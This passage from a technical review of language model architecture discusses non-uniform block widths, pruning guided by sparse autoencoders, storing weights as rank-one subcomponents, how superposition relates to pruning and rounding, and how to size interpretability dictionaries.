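The design also reduces the average width by about 11%, because the number of parameters in a block grows roughly with the square of its width. Two blocks of widths 1 and 7 have about as many parameters as two of width 5 (1 + 49 = 25 + 25), but their average width is 4 instead of 5. A smaller average width means less memory for the keys and values that attention stores. But current software and hardware work best with identical blocks, and Wu and colleagues aren't calling for immediate adoption.

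The gain may come partly from a wider residual stream. The stream has to be as wide as the widest block, and the width rule makes the first and last blocks nearly twice as wide as uniform ones. When later blocks received zeros in place of the numbers that had bypassed the narrow middle blocks, the gain at 500 million parameters shrank from 0.039 to 0.014. The model seems to benefit from carrying early information past the narrow blocks, which fits Csordás and colleagues' suggestion that the width of the stream is a bottleneck.

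A profile of the activations would have suggested only part of this design. The position of the waist fits the finding that many blocks in the second half can be removed with little loss in performance, and the waist comes after the main peak in intrinsic dimension. But the blocks are already narrower than those of a uniform network a little over a quarter of the way through, where that peak would be a reason to make them wider.

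In the uniform model, however, the variance of the residual stream was concentrated in very few directions in the middle layers, which suggests spare room there. The two activation profiles would therefore lead to opposite design choices for some of the same blocks.

The main results, converted to loss, are:

| Study | What varies | Parameters | Best shape tested | Change from uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
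| Baroian and Notebomer | MLPs and attention heads | 180 million | Large ends and middle | −0.066 |
| Bayat and colleagues | MLPs | 440 million | Wide early, narrow late | −0.120 |
| Mudarisov and colleagues | MLPs | 440 million | Set by geometric work | −0.019 |
| Wu and colleagues | Whole blocks | 2 billion | Narrow at three quarters of depth | −0.025 |

The first figure becomes a loss of 0.019 if the baseline is the 12-block uniform model. The studies also change different parts of the block, so the shapes don't necessarily contradict one another. But even studies of MLP width alone disagree. Bayat and colleagues describe work by Ikeda and co-authors (2025) in which MLPs in the middle of the network mostly did best, although early ones did best in the deepest models. Ikeda and co-authors removed some MLPs completely, which may explain the difference.

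### Compression guided by sparse autoencoders

Gupta tested whether feature measurements can improve compression, and writes that no earlier work had used them to make compression decisions. The experiment used GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million parameters and 384 attention heads. Gupta trained a small SAE on each head and combined three measurements into a score called capability density: the share of latents that are active often enough to count, the entropy of their activation frequencies, and how much the sets of active latents overlap between different kinds of text. The method was meant to keep more of the weights in heads with high scores.

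The test removed half the weights, smallest first, from the matrices that write the heads' outputs. Perplexity rose from 26.68 to 27.57 when all heads were pruned equally, to 27.87 with the guided allocation, and to 27.86 with an inverted allocation that removed more from the heads with high scores.

The guided and inverted allocations did equally badly, as we would expect if the score were unrelated to what the heads need. Similarly, in the two-block example, an uneven split did the same harm in either direction when the blocks had equal needs. The score also did not predict the damage from removing single heads (r = −0.066, p = 0.20).

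Gupta emphasises that the score is almost uncorrelated with Wanda's (−0.054) and is therefore a new signal. Random scores would also be uncorrelated with Wanda's, so the low correlation doesn't show that the signal is useful.

This experiment is too limited to rule out the idea. The SAEs were trained on only 65,536 tokens and used 25 active latents to rebuild 64 numbers, so their representations were barely sparse. Gupta also points out that the heads had similar scores, from 0.63 to 0.80, and that perplexity may miss damage to reasoning. The perplexity test covered only 32 passages, and the capability score does not measure superposition directly. Larger models with well-trained SAEs could give a different result, but the evidence so far is against using feature counts this way.

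### Storing a block as rank-one pieces

Parameter decomposition is a more direct route to compression because its subcomponents are pieces of the weights. In the 67-million-parameter model of Bushnaq and colleagues, block 1 has the fewest alive subcomponents. Its four attention matrices have 386 in total (15, 48, 226 and 97).

A rank-one piece of a 768 × 768 matrix is the product of two vectors, so it takes 2 × 768 = 1,536 numbers to store. If the other pieces were unnecessary, the four matrices could be stored as these 386 pieces, which take 592,896 numbers, about 25% of the 2,359,296 in the full matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues don't make this calculation, which is based only on their counts and the matrix sizes.

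Storing subcomponents separately saves no space once a 768 × 768 matrix has 384 of them, or a 768 × 3,072 MLP matrix has about 614. Block 1 has 462 alive subcomponents in its two MLP matrices, which would take about 38% of those matrices' original storage. The whole block would take about 33%. Block 0 has 3,709 alive subcomponents, an average of 618 for each of its six matrices, so storing them separately would save nothing if they were evenly spread.

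Before anyone relied on the saving in block 1, they would have to delete the block's dead subcomponents and the remainder term, leave all the alive subcomponents on, and measure the loss. Bushnaq and colleagues report two related tests. The loss rose from 2.71 to 2.72 when they removed the remainder but kept every subcomponent in the model, and to 2.94 when they kept only the subcomponents with some causal importance on each token. The proposed test lies between these, since it would delete the dead subcomponents but keep the alive ones even on tokens where they are unimportant.

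Small increases in loss can also erase the benefit of a large share of training. The original model had already reached a loss of 2.72 after 82% of its training, so a rise of 0.01 to that level loses the benefit of almost a fifth of the training compute. At a loss of 2.94, the benefit of only about 12% of that compute remains.

Another important test would be to compare the result with singular value decomposition, a standard method for finding the closest approximation to a matrix at any chosen rank. If singular value decomposition did as well at ranks 15, 48, 226 and 97, the subcomponent counts would have helped only in choosing the ranks. If it did as well with rank 96 for all four matrices, which takes almost the same storage, the counts wouldn't have helped at all.

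Even a good result would apply only to the trained model, since a new model might need the full matrices to learn well.

### Pruning and rounding a crowded block

A block with a lot of superposition may be fragile because many features share each neuron, and deleting a neuron weakens all the features that use it. If every feature had its own neuron, an engineer could delete the least useful features and leave the others intact.

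If the feature directions are close to random, deleting a fraction f of the dimensions multiplies the variance of the interference relative to the signal by 1/(1 − f), so deleting half of them doubles it. Light pruning would therefore make every feature slightly harder to read without losing any, but heavier pruning could make many features unreadable at about the same time.

Large models fail abruptly under compression. Gupta, Ma and co-authors (2026) found that performance collapses once structured pruning, which removes whole units, reaches 30% to 45% of a model, or once pruning of single weights reaches 55% to 65%. For rounding, the limit was about 3 bits per weight. Superposition could contribute to this, but so could errors that build up from layer to layer and the loss of a few essential weights.

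Rounding affects a crowded matrix differently. Suppose an m × m matrix combines n mechanisms, each of which reads one random direction and writes another, all of length 1. Every entry is a sum of n small terms with a typical size of √n/m. If rounding changes each entry by about ε times this size, a single active feature produces a total squared error of

m × ε²n/m² = ε²n/m

Interference from the other mechanisms already has a total squared size of about n/m. Adding mechanisms therefore increases the rounding error, but the error stays at a fraction ε² of the interference the block already tolerates. If the available values are evenly spaced from three typical sizes below zero to three above it, ε² is about 1% at 4 bits, 5% at 3 bits and 19% at 2 bits.

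This is a reason to doubt a simple link between superposition and fragility, but that reasoning may be too optimistic. Training can arrange interference so that the nonlinear function removes most of it, but rounding errors are not arranged this way. A crowded block might also be close to the point where any extra noise causes mistakes.

There is little evidence on whether superposition can guide model design or compression. Bereska and colleagues relate their superposition measure to adversarial attacks, but an attacker chooses changes whose effects add up, while rounding errors aren't chosen that way. Their narrowed sequence-reversal transformers don't test ordinary pruning, because the researchers trained a new map into the smaller space each time. Gupta came closer to testing pruning by removing heads, and found no relation between the feature score and the resulting damage.

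### Dictionary size and interpretability effort

Researchers who want to understand a model have to decide how large a dictionary to use for each layer. The number of features or mechanisms bears directly on that choice, whereas it is only a proxy for the value of extra parameters. A mistake is also less serious here, because it wastes computing time or misses some features but doesn't damage the model.

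Researchers usually treat all layers alike, as He and colleagues did with their SAEs. Bushnaq and colleagues gave every block 9,728 possible subcomponents, of which 38% were alive in block 0, 9% in block 1, 20% in block 2 and 36% in block 3. Giving each block twice as many possible subcomponents as it had alive would take 19,944 in total, about half of the 38,912 they used. Their run with half the capacity found about as many subcomponents as the others, so a total of this size is probably enough. A short first run could show how to divide that total among the blocks and matrices.

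The same approach is less reliable for SAEs, because a larger dictionary usually yields more latents. Researchers could instead add latents wherever they most reduce the reconstruction's effect on the loss, without waiting for the count to level off. They can test this method without retraining the language model. It addresses the allocation problem from the start of the section, with latents in place of neurons.

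Dictionary size is also a poor guide to the work needed to explain a prediction, because that work depends more on how many items are active at once. In Bushnaq and colleagues' model, an average token uses 45 subcomponents in block 0, 19 in block 1, 50 in block 2 and 92 in block 3. Block 0 has the most alive subcomponents, but block 3 accounts for 45% of those used on an average token. A researcher might therefore give block 0 the largest dictionary but spend the most time explaining block 3.
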